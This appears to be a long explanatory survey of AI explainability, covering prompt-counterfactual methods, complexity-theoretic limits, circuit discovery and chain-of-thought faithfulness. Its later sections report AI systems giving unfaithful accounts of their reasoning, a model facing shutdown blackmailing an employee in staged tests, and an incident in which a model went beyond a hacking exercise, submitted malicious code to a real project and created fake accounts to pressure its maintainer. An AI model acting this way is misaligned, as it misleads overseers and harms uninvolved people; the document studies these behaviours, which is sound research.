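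Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, let the wording vary and measure one property of whatever the model writes. They look for the smallest part of a prompt whose removal changes that property. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as toxicity, and a classifier that measures it.
2. Generate several outputs from the prompt, combine their scores into one number, and set a threshold.
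3. Replace each word with underscores in turn, generate new outputs, and check whether the number falls below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest.

A set of words counts as an explanation if masking all of them brings the number below the threshold but masking only some of them doesn't. With ten outputs per version, checking each word of a 20-word prompt takes 210 generations, while exact Shapley values for 20 inputs take more than 10 million. The result is narrower than Shapley values, because it identifies a change that would be enough but doesn't measure how much each word contributed.

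Goethals and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The average sentiment of the stories was negative, and it was positive when "horrible" was removed from the prompt. The word therefore explains the average sentiment. But many of the stories written without it were still negative, so if the question had been how to make very negative stories rare, the method would have given a different explanation or none.

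The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 1B. In one, the models wrote articles from news headlines, and a classifier labelled each article as left, centre or right. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, OLMo wrote a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but masking "to" also reduced it, to 1 of 10. The method can therefore find influences that a person reading the prompt would miss, though it doesn't explain why "to" matters.

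Some of the words it finds may have no effect. In the toxicity test, the threshold was 5 toxic outputs in 100, and OLMo had produced 6 from one prompt. If the true rate was 6 percent, another 100 outputs from the same prompt would include fewer than 5 toxic ones about 28 percent of the time. The researchers had also picked the prompts with the highest counts, and such counts tend to fall on a second run.

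Tests on new prompts provide better evidence. The researchers took the 20 words that most consistently explained right-leaning articles and found 100 headlines that they had not yet used and that contained many of these words. Given these headlines, OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4 percent.

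The other two tests were less convincing. Prompts built from the words that explained toxicity produced toxic text 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for prompts built from any words in the most toxic prompts. Rewriting the sentences that explained negative stories made the stories only slightly less negative than rewriting random sentences did. Each difference could be due to chance.

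### Explaining an edited image

A similar approach works for programs that edit a photo according to a written instruction. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Hull, presents a method called gSMILE, which creates variations of the instruction, often 30 of them, applies each one to the photo, and measures how much the result differs from the original edit. It then fits an additive formula to these measurements, in which variations closer to the original instruction count more. Each word's score is its weight in the formula.

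Given variations of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing", the image-editing model InstructPix2Pix produced snowy scenes when the word "snowing" was included but not when it was left out.

That instruction has seven words, so there are only 128 subsets to test. The difficulty is in the output, because gSMILE reduces millions of bits to one distance. A word that covers the roofs with snow and a word that alters someone's face could receive the same score. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure the roofs and the face separately.

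In *PXGen*, Huang, Weng and Yang (2025) explain an image generator through examples instead of words. They trained a small generator on 4,000 handwritten 0s and had it redraw about 56,000 other handwritten digits. They checked how typical each digit looked in the model's internal code and how accurately the model redrew it. Some digits looked typical but came out as 0s. The model redrew some 1s accurately, even though it was trained only on 0s. Results like these show what a generator can and can't draw, but not why it produced a particular picture.

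### Why token explanations don't add up to a plot

Explaining a text one token at a time produces a long list of reasons and still leaves out important information. For a 500-token answer, listing the three most influential passages for each token would give 1,500 reasons.

Text is harder to explain partly because each token's explanation treats the earlier tokens as fixed. Suppose a chatbot reads a patient's records and writes, "The patient is allergic to penicillin. A different antibiotic would be safer." Only one passage in the records mentions the allergy. *ContextCite* holds the first sentence fixed when it scores each passage's effect on the second. Deleting the passage may then barely affect the second sentence, because the chatbot's own text still mentions the allergy. The passage could therefore score near zero, even though the chatbot would not have given the advice without it.

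The logarithm of a text's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so Shapley values calculated for each token on this scale add up to those for the whole text. But the total explains only why the model was likely to produce that exact wording. The same argument can be made with every sentence reworded, so an explanation of the wording may explain little about the argument.

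Many important properties of a text or image depend on how distant parts relate to each other. In a detective story, muddy boots in the second paragraph become a clue only when the last paragraph reveals that the gardener is the thief. The word "muddy" is easy to explain from the words around it, but that explanation leaves out the plot. Two paragraphs can contradict each other even if each is reasonable alone. In a picture, the balance between a tall tree on the left and a bright window on the right isn't a property of any single point.

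Later parts can also affect earlier ones if the model plans ahead. The rhyme that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed from "rabbit" to "mouse" was in the model's internal state before the model wrote it. An explanation that links each word only to the text before it wouldn't show such a plan.

To explain a plot or an argument, a researcher can generate complete texts from altered prompts and measure a property of each, such as whether the gardener is guilty, but someone has to choose that property. Measuring complete texts also captures the indirect effect of the allergy record, because the chatbot rewrites both sentences.

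### What is lost by choosing

One could reasonably reply that nobody needs every bit explained. A patient reading generated advice wants to know why it recommends a particular dose and doesn't need an explanation of its punctuation. People also explain their own decisions selectively, and listeners rarely object. If only a few properties of the output matter, the millions of bits are irrelevant, and prompt-counterfactual explanations show that studying one property can be practical.

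The reply is right about the amount of detail, but it doesn't specify who chooses the properties. Schneider suggests that software could choose them automatically to meet an objective, such as satisfying the reader or explaining the features that are most surprising or have the greatest effect. These objectives can conflict. For example, explaining the tone of a polite letter that rejects an insurance claim might satisfy the reader, but the reason for the rejection has a far greater effect.

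The organisation that uses a model often chooses what to include in an explanation. Goethals and colleagues point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people significantly affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation of the decision's "main elements". The organisation that made the decision must supply the explanation, so in practice it has considerable influence over which elements count as main.

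Problems that nobody thought to measure can go unnoticed. A hospital might check AI-written summaries for tone and length, and get accurate explanations of both, yet miss that the summaries leave out an allergy. Omissions are especially easy to miss because there is no word or sentence to ask about, and a text leaves out an unlimited number of things.

The measuring tool can also distort the explanation. In the headline experiment, "Netanyahu" was one of the words that often explained right-leaning articles. That might reflect how the models write about Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, or the classifier might tend to label articles as right-leaning when they mention him. Human readers could check a sample of the articles to find out.

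If researchers save the texts they generate, others can later measure a property that the first team hadn't considered, such as whether each summary mentions the allergy, without running the model again. They couldn't do this with only a saved table of toxicity scores or of probabilities for the original wording.

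## Is a short and fully faithful explanation provably impossible?

Every model is a fully faithful explanation of itself, but nobody could read billions of parameters, so a usable explanation would have to be far shorter. Several mathematical results appear to rule out a short explanation that matches a model exactly. Their central theorems are sound, but people often draw conclusions that the proofs don't support.

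### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take a text that repeats "01" a million times. It has two million digits, but a Python program of 21 characters prints it:

`print("01" * 1000000)`

Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny. For two million digits from coin flips, the shortest program would almost certainly be about as long as the digits themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

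The choice of programming language matters little. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so switching languages changes the complexity by at most the length of the translator. A bigger drawback is that no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Finding a short program that outputs an object proves that its complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is high.

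### The complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that gives one output for each input. An explanation is a simpler function g that takes the same inputs and tries to give the same outputs. K(f) and K(g) are the lengths of the shortest programs that compute them. The complexity gap theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

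Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the theorem, suppose g agrees with f on every input. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. K(f) therefore can't be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

The proof is correct, but it adds almost nothing to the definition. K(f) is defined as the length of the shortest program for f, so no shorter program computes f. The argument doesn't need the constant c, and it uses no facts about AI.

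The answer depends much more on what counts as an explanation. Rao's g has to replace the model, but people usually want a true statement about the model. The statement "This program rejects every applicant under 18" is short and can be correct for every input, even though it leaves out how the program treats adults. The theorem doesn't restrict statements like this.

A short program can also be impossible to understand. Someone could fill a network with 405 billion random weights generated from a 64-bit seed. A few lines of code and the seed would describe the network exactly, so its Kolmogorov complexity would be very low. But reading those lines wouldn't help anyone predict the network's outputs.

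### How wrong must a simple explanation be?

The theorem guarantees only that a short explanation will get at least one output wrong. Suppose a yes-or-no program has 10¹⁵ possible inputs and follows a simple rule on all of them except a million chosen at random. Listing the exceptions takes about 31 million bits, so the program is very complex. The simple rule still predicts the program's output correctly on all but one input in a billion.

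Rao also looks at functions whose outputs are each decided by a coin flip. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,048,576 input combinations, each with its own output. According to Rao's theorem, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of outputs will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the combinations. This can't be right, because an explanation could list 80 percent of the outputs, guess "yes" for the rest, and be wrong for only about 10 percent of the combinations. Rao's calculation does work for explanations up to about 18 percent as long as the full list.

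Trained models are far from random, however. They can answer questions that weren't in their training data because their outputs follow patterns, and a shorter description can use those patterns.

Rao's conclusion that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs depends on one way of describing a function. For smooth functions, whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, Rao divides the range of inputs into small boxes and stores one output per box. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. But a weighted sum of 20 inputs is also smooth, and its 20 weights describe it exactly. It is therefore also a counterexample to the minimum error that Rao states for every smooth function.

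Finding an explanation that works near one input is never harder than finding one that works for all inputs, because an explanation that works for all inputs also works near that one. Rao also argues that local explanations can be extremely short. Suppose a health-risk score changes by at most 2 points per year of age, and an error of 1 point is acceptable. If a patient scores 70, anyone within six months of their age scores within 1 point of that. "People about your age score about 70" is then a valid local explanation, though it doesn't tell the patient why they score 70.

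For wider ranges, Rao divides the neighbourhood into small regions and claims that a short program can still give the right value for each. The program can easily work out which region an input is in, but it must also store the values, which takes space. The proof therefore works only where a single value is accurate enough for the whole neighbourhood.

### What follows for regulation

Rao applies the gap theorem to law and concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Rao assumes that people can understand explanations only up to some level of complexity. Any model above that level will differ from every understandable explanation on some input.

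This proves that the error is above zero, but not that it is large enough to matter. Rao says that the error becomes significant as the gap in complexity widens, but the program with a million exceptions shows that the average error can be tiny even when the gap is huge. Rao's main bound uses the largest error on any single input, so it doesn't reflect how many answers are wrong.

Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy, because it requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output while remaining accurate. The theorem doesn't show that these requirements conflict, because a user can interpret an output without a short program that reproduces every output.

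Rao's practical advice is sounder. Rao recommends that a rule state which inputs an explanation must cover, how much error is acceptable, and how complicated the explanation may be, with stricter limits on error for riskier uses. A company can't tell whether it has complied with a rule that requires "full explainability" without such limits.

### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a less obvious result, which also covers models that choose their outputs at random. They argue that four conditions can't all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is easy to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. Their only assumption about what people can understand is that an understandable explanation must be short. They then show that a completely faithful explanation of a model that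 performs well in a complex environment can't be short.

Their inequality for a single prompt is:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

- The prompt is x, and y is an output that the environment supplies as correct, such as an expert's answer.
- Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, so the first term is the surprisal of y. A good model has a low average surprisal.
- The explanation of the model's behaviour on this prompt is e. It has |e| characters, each taking up to L bits. For basic English text, L is 7.
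- C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. In a complex environment, this is high on average.
- The constant c is the same for every model, prompt and output.

The surprisal of a correct output plus the length of the explanation can't be much less than the complexity of that output. If the output is complex and the model gives it a high probability, the explanation has to be long.

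An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can read e and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

The proof makes the explanation e part of a program that prints y. Since e gives the probability of every output, the program can divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each output, with lengths equal to their probabilities. A binary number in y's segment then identifies y. If three outputs have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the second output's segment runs from 0.5 to 0.75, and the two binary digits "10" are enough to identify it. In general, identifying y this way takes at most about four bits more than its surprisal.

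A program made up of a fixed decoder, the explanation and these digits prints y, so by definition it can't be shorter than C(y | x). The small logarithmic term is the length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant is the length of the decoder.

Complexity from pure chance doesn't require a longer explanation. If the task is to produce the results of 1,000 coin flips, a typical correct output has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Its surprisal under the best possible model is also 1,000 bits, so the inequality holds even with a very short explanation, such as "every sequence is equally likely".

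However, some prompts have a single correct answer that is arbitrary. Suzuki and Wang imagine an environment that always supplies the same long, patternless text. A perfect model gives that text a probability of 1, so the text's surprisal is zero and the explanation must contain all of the text's information.

### How long an explanation can the inequality demand?

Any output can be printed by a program that simply contains it. The complexity C(y | x) is therefore never more than the length of y plus a constant, and the inequality can never demand an explanation much longer than the output, measured in bits. Leaving the constants aside, the maximums are:

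| Output | Maximum information | Longest explanation the inequality can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token answer, vocabulary of 100,000 | about 8,300 bits | about 1,190 characters |
| Uncompressed colour image, 1024 by 1024 | about 25 million bits | about 3.6 million characters |

An English answer of 500 tokens usually has around 2,000 characters, so even the maximum is shorter than the answer. It is also within human capacity. Suzuki and Wang cite a record of 70,000 memorised digits of π, which is up to 233,000 bits, or 28 times the maximum.

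The inequality requires a 3.6-million-character explanation of the image only if the image has no patterns and no other image would be correct. Reading that explanation would take about 55 hours at 238 words a minute, the speed Suzuki and Wang use. Real pictures contain patterns that a program can compress, and many different images would satisfy a request for a picture of a dog, so much of the remaining detail is chance.

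If a model uses greedy decoding, its output can serve as the explanation. A program can calculate the probability of every possible output from the statement "Given this prompt, the model always writes the following text", followed by the text, because that text has a probability of 1 and all others have 0. This explanation meets the definition of complete faithfulness, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked why the model gave its answer.

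The inequality gives only a minimum length, so a full description of a sampling model's probabilities could be much longer. But the inequality doesn't prove that a short and completely faithful explanation of a single answer is impossible.

Suzuki and Wang note only that an explanation covering every prompt must be at least about as long as one covering a single prompt. Applying their proof to many prompts at once gives a much stronger result. Suppose a model has memorised a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers. One number holds about 33 bits, so the inequality for one prompt requires at least about five characters. A program could use an explanation covering every prompt to print all million numbers, so that explanation would need about 33 million bits, or 4.7 million characters.

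A short and complete explanation is therefore impossible for any model that stores enough unrelated facts, but a short partial explanation is still possible. For example, "The model looks up the person's name and copies the stored number" could be true and useful without including any phone numbers.

Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulating AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover partly faithful explanations, and that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. They regard the claim that no short program can write well as a hypothesis, supported by the long history of failed attempts before large language models.

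### Short explanations that are hard to find

Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time. A short explanation may exist but take far too long to find.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, even if finding one is hard. Sudoku on ever larger grids is an example. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

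Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems above NP, for which even checking a proposed solution seems to be hard. Solving one means determining whether there is a choice that works against every possible response, as in "Is there a move that wins whatever my opponent does next?"

Some questions about a single decision have exactly this form. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan. A "sufficient reason" is a set of facts about the applicant, such as having no income and an unpaid debt, that guarantees the rejection whatever the other facts are. Finding the smallest one requires searching for a set that guarantees the rejection under every combination of the other facts. Checking every set against every combination takes about 3.5 billion checks with 20 yes-or-no facts, and with 100 facts the number of checks has 48 digits.

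Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for three types of yes-or-no classifier. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, classify an input by applying a series of tests. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The third type is a standard neural network with several layers.

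| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a "yes"? | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

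The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers are easy to check. Deciding whether a reason is sufficient is one such problem, because a single counterexample shows that it isn't. The class #P covers the corresponding counting problems, which researchers believe are harder still.

Neural networks do at least as badly as the other two types on every question, which fits the common view that they are harder to explain. Under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest change is harder for some deep networks (for example, with 36 layers) than for shallow ones (with 6).

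However, these results describe the worst case. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly for every network, but a typical network may still be easy to analyse. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often treat as a model of interpretability. Yet anyone can follow a small tree from the first question to the decision and get a correct explanation, though not always the shortest one. For perceptrons, counting is hard only if the count must be exact, because a fast method can approximate it to any chosen precision.

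### Finding circuits

The search for circuits inside a model has similar limits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable for networks with several layers, in some cases even when an approximate answer is enough. They also found less demanding versions that are tractable.

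The difficulty depends partly on what "smallest" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four standards, using an invented model with two inputs, A and B. Its output is on when an odd number of its six parts are on. Part 1 copies B, parts 2 and 3 copy A, parts 4 and 5 each compute A XOR B, and part 6 is always off. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals B.

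| Standard | Parts in a circuit that meets it | Why a smaller circuit may exist |
|---|---|---|
| At least one part is essential | 1 to 6 | Part 6 does nothing |
| Removing any single part breaks the circuit | 1, 2 and 3 | Parts 2 and 3 can be removed together |
| Removing any part or group breaks the circuit | 2 and 4 | Part 1 alone also works |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | 1 | It can't |

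The weakest standard is easy to meet. Adolfi's team used a binary search, which removes components in a fixed order and repeatedly halves the range containing the point where the circuit stops working. With 1,000 components, this takes about ten tests. Meeting the second standard can take about a million, because the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components.

For the strictest standard, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components where every working circuit must include at least one component from each group. The size of the smallest set that meets this requirement is therefore a minimum size for any working circuit. Finding that set is itself NP-complete, but modern software often solves such problems quickly. In some runs, a simple search that removed one component at a time found a circuit of that minimum size, which proved that no smaller working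 circuit existed.

### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues also produced circuits that provably match the model over a range of inputs. Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it might fail on an input that differs only slightly from those in the sample. Hadad's team joined the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They used a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's possible outputs, to prove that the model's and the circuit's logits never differ by more than a set amount. The proof covers every image within a small distance of the images they selected.

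They tested this on four small vision networks, with 100 circuits for each network and method. Of the circuits found by ordinary sampling, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent stayed close to the model over the whole range. All the verified circuits did, because the search removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the circuit would still match. The verified circuits weren't much larger. On a set of small colour photographs, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for the sampled circuits.

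The verified search took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than a second. It took up to 90 minutes to prove that a circuit also works when the discarded components take any of their normal values, instead of being set to zero or an average.

Researchers can therefore prove that an explanation is faithful over a limited range of inputs, to within a small error. Verifiers can't yet handle the largest models, though Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve. The certificate guarantees only that the chosen components are enough to reproduce the model's output, so a researcher still has to work out what those components compute.

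## Can asking the model, or re-running it many times, stand in for an explanation of its workings?

Analyzing a model's components is slow, and nobody has fully explained a model as large as those behind popular chatbots. Two shortcuts avoid this work. One is to ask the model why it gave an answer, or to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The other is to run the model many times, change one thing, and see how often the outcome changes.

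### What models leave out of their own accounts

A model's description of how it reached an answer is also an output, and it need not match the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found a mismatch when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In their graph, one path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its output described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

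Early tests found that a chain of thought may not show how a model reached its answer, although it seems more trustworthy because the model writes it before the answer and takes it in as input while answering. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews two of these tests, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that a model could choose an answer because of a superficial cue in the prompt, then write reasoning that justified it on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and models could still reach the right answer.

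Those models had not been trained to reason at length, as current ones are. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two models with that training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model every multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the model switched to A when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

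Claude acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, averaged over six kinds of hint. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

These rates apply to a fairly special case, in which a model can copy a hinted answer in one step without needing to write about the hint. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, used hints that a model could exploit only by working through them in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, they report that the models then almost always revealed that they were using the hints.

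Researchers can also catch unfaithful accounts without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason. Reasoning models did better on this test than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

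Models also mention some kinds of hint more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide this difference. Perhaps the model has to deal in writing with a hint that conflicts with its working, but not with one that agrees.

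### Why the reasoning is still useful evidence

A chain of thought can be part of the calculation. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when it passes from earlier tokens to later ones. A model with 48 layers therefore can't carry out 1,000 steps that each depend on the last unless it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. If a model multiplies two long numbers by writing out partial products, and changing one of those products changes the total, the model is using the written products to calculate the total.

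A model generates each written token in a separate forward pass, and most of the computation in that pass does not appear in the text. The text is like a mathematician's scrap paper, which may contain essential steps but omit the reason for trying one method first.

What a chain of thought contains is therefore more informative than what it omits. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, that is a good reason to investigate, but it may also cheat without writing about it. *Lie to Me* also describes work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", since a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

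Researchers can check whether a written reasoning step matters by changing it and seeing what the model does next. But *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* notes that such tests arguably measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than its internal workings.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Re-running a model many times samples from its distribution of outputs. If 50 of 100 runs recommend surgery, the best estimate of the true rate is 50 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

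Rare behaviours need far more runs. If a behaviour has a true rate of 1 percent, the chance that 300 independent runs all miss it is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs has about a one-in-twenty chance of not appearing in 300 runs. One in twenty is the usual threshold for ruling out a rate, so a tester who sees no occurrences in 300 runs can exclude rates above about 1 percent but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n runs without the behaviour is 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. A service that answers a million requests a day would produce a 1-percent behaviour about 10,000 times a day.

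The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of interest. Sending one prompt 300 times to a batch-invariant server with greedy decoding gives the same answer 300 times, which is no more informative than a single run. Sampling with 300 different seeds makes the runs independent for that prompt but leaves every other prompt untested.

### Resampling one step

Repeated runs can also show which steps in a chain of thought influence the answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses a question that asks a model how many binary digits it takes to write the base-16 number 66666. The model starts by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

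To measure the influence of one sentence, the researchers keep everything before it and have the model continue 100 times from that point, writing a new sentence each time. They do the same with the original sentence left in place. Some of the new sentences mean almost the same as the original, so the researchers discard those runs. They then compare the final answers:

importance = Σ p(a) × log₂[p(a) / q(a)]

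Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. In an invented example, a sentence proposing to check the result raises the share of runs that answer 19 from 40 to 90 percent, and all other runs answer 20. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 1.08 bits. The importance would be zero if the shares were the same with and without the sentence.

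Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

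An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, gives a different result. By that measure, calculations matter most, because the model often can't give the right answer until it has done them. But once the model has chosen a plan, it may do the same calculations nearly every time, so resampling attributes more importance to the sentence where it chose the plan. Neither method is wrong, because they measure different things.

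Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results agreed with resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. They consider this correlation substantial, given that blocking captures only direct effects and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for one method to replace the other.

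Noise is a particular problem for single sentences. When the true rate is 50 percent, two sets of 100 runs can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. An average solution had 144 sentences, so about seven would show a larger difference even if none had any influence. Averages over many sentences of one type are more reliable. The method also takes a lot of computation, since 144 sentences require about 14,400 continuations.

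When a researcher removes an idea once, the model often restates it later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples each time the idea returns and measures how persistent it is. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. The study also examined staged scenarios in which a model facing shutdown sometimes blackmailed an employee. Models wrote sentences about preserving themselves, but resampling those sentences had little effect on how often they chose blackmail, so the stated motive was a poor guide to the cause.

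*Thought Branches* also helps explain why models don't mention hints. A hint can make small changes to many sentences, which add up to a different answer. A reader may therefore find no single sentence that reveals the hint's influence.

### Can anyone repeat the experiment at will?

In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) compare generative models with the systems that sciences such as ecology study, where behaviour arises from many interacting parts. They argue that models are easier to study than most of these systems because researchers can repeat experiments on them at will. For example, a researcher with a copy of a model can delete one sentence from its input and run it again a thousand times, while an ecologist can't repeat last year's drought with one species missing.

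This argument is strong when a model has public parameters and runs on the researcher's own machines, but it applies less well to training. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers can't train large models from scratch, so they can repeat a model's behaviour but not the process that produced it. Repeating the training is the experiment researchers would most like to run to find out why a model came to behave in a particular way.

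Outsiders may not know the full input to a hosted model, and the company can change or withdraw the model between runs. If the service hides the chain of thought, outsiders also cannot resample it.

Long agent runs, in which a model takes many actions with tools, are also hard to analyse. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. Running it 100 times would produce almost 1.3 billion tokens for someone to read. Evaluators increasingly use other language models to do the reading, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that this gives evaluators a lot of freedom in interpreting a run, which makes the analysis itself harder to reproduce. Their software links every label to the part of the transcript it came from, so a person can check it.

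Agents are also hard to re-run because they change the world they act in. A researcher can't undo an email that a stranger has already read, for example. The researcher has to simulate the agent's environment instead, and the model may detect that it is in a simulation.

### Replaying an attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, faced all of these problems after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer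 to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake because it lacked the information to know that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the run.

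When an agent's history gets too long, its software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then let the model continue from that point, rather than from the beginning, for up to 50 turns. A program without internet access simulated realistic replies to the model's actions.

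The researchers added between 0 and 16 clarifications about the maintainer to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

The clarifications about the victim changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent, but the fall from 25 to 3 is far too large to be chance.

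Asking the model would therefore have given a badly misleading prediction of its behaviour. The result also depended on the question. Five of the six other models tested often attacked in situations where they had said a real person would be harmed. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two of the others showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour.

Depending on the model, the chain of thought contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack.

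### Which explanations survived

A lack of information can't explain the behaviour in the replays, because the model attacked even when given all 16 clarifications. The misleading words in the original summary weren't necessary either, since the researchers had removed them from every replay, though they may have contributed to the original attack. The replays also begin after the model has prepared its malicious code, so they show why it continued, which may differ from why it started.

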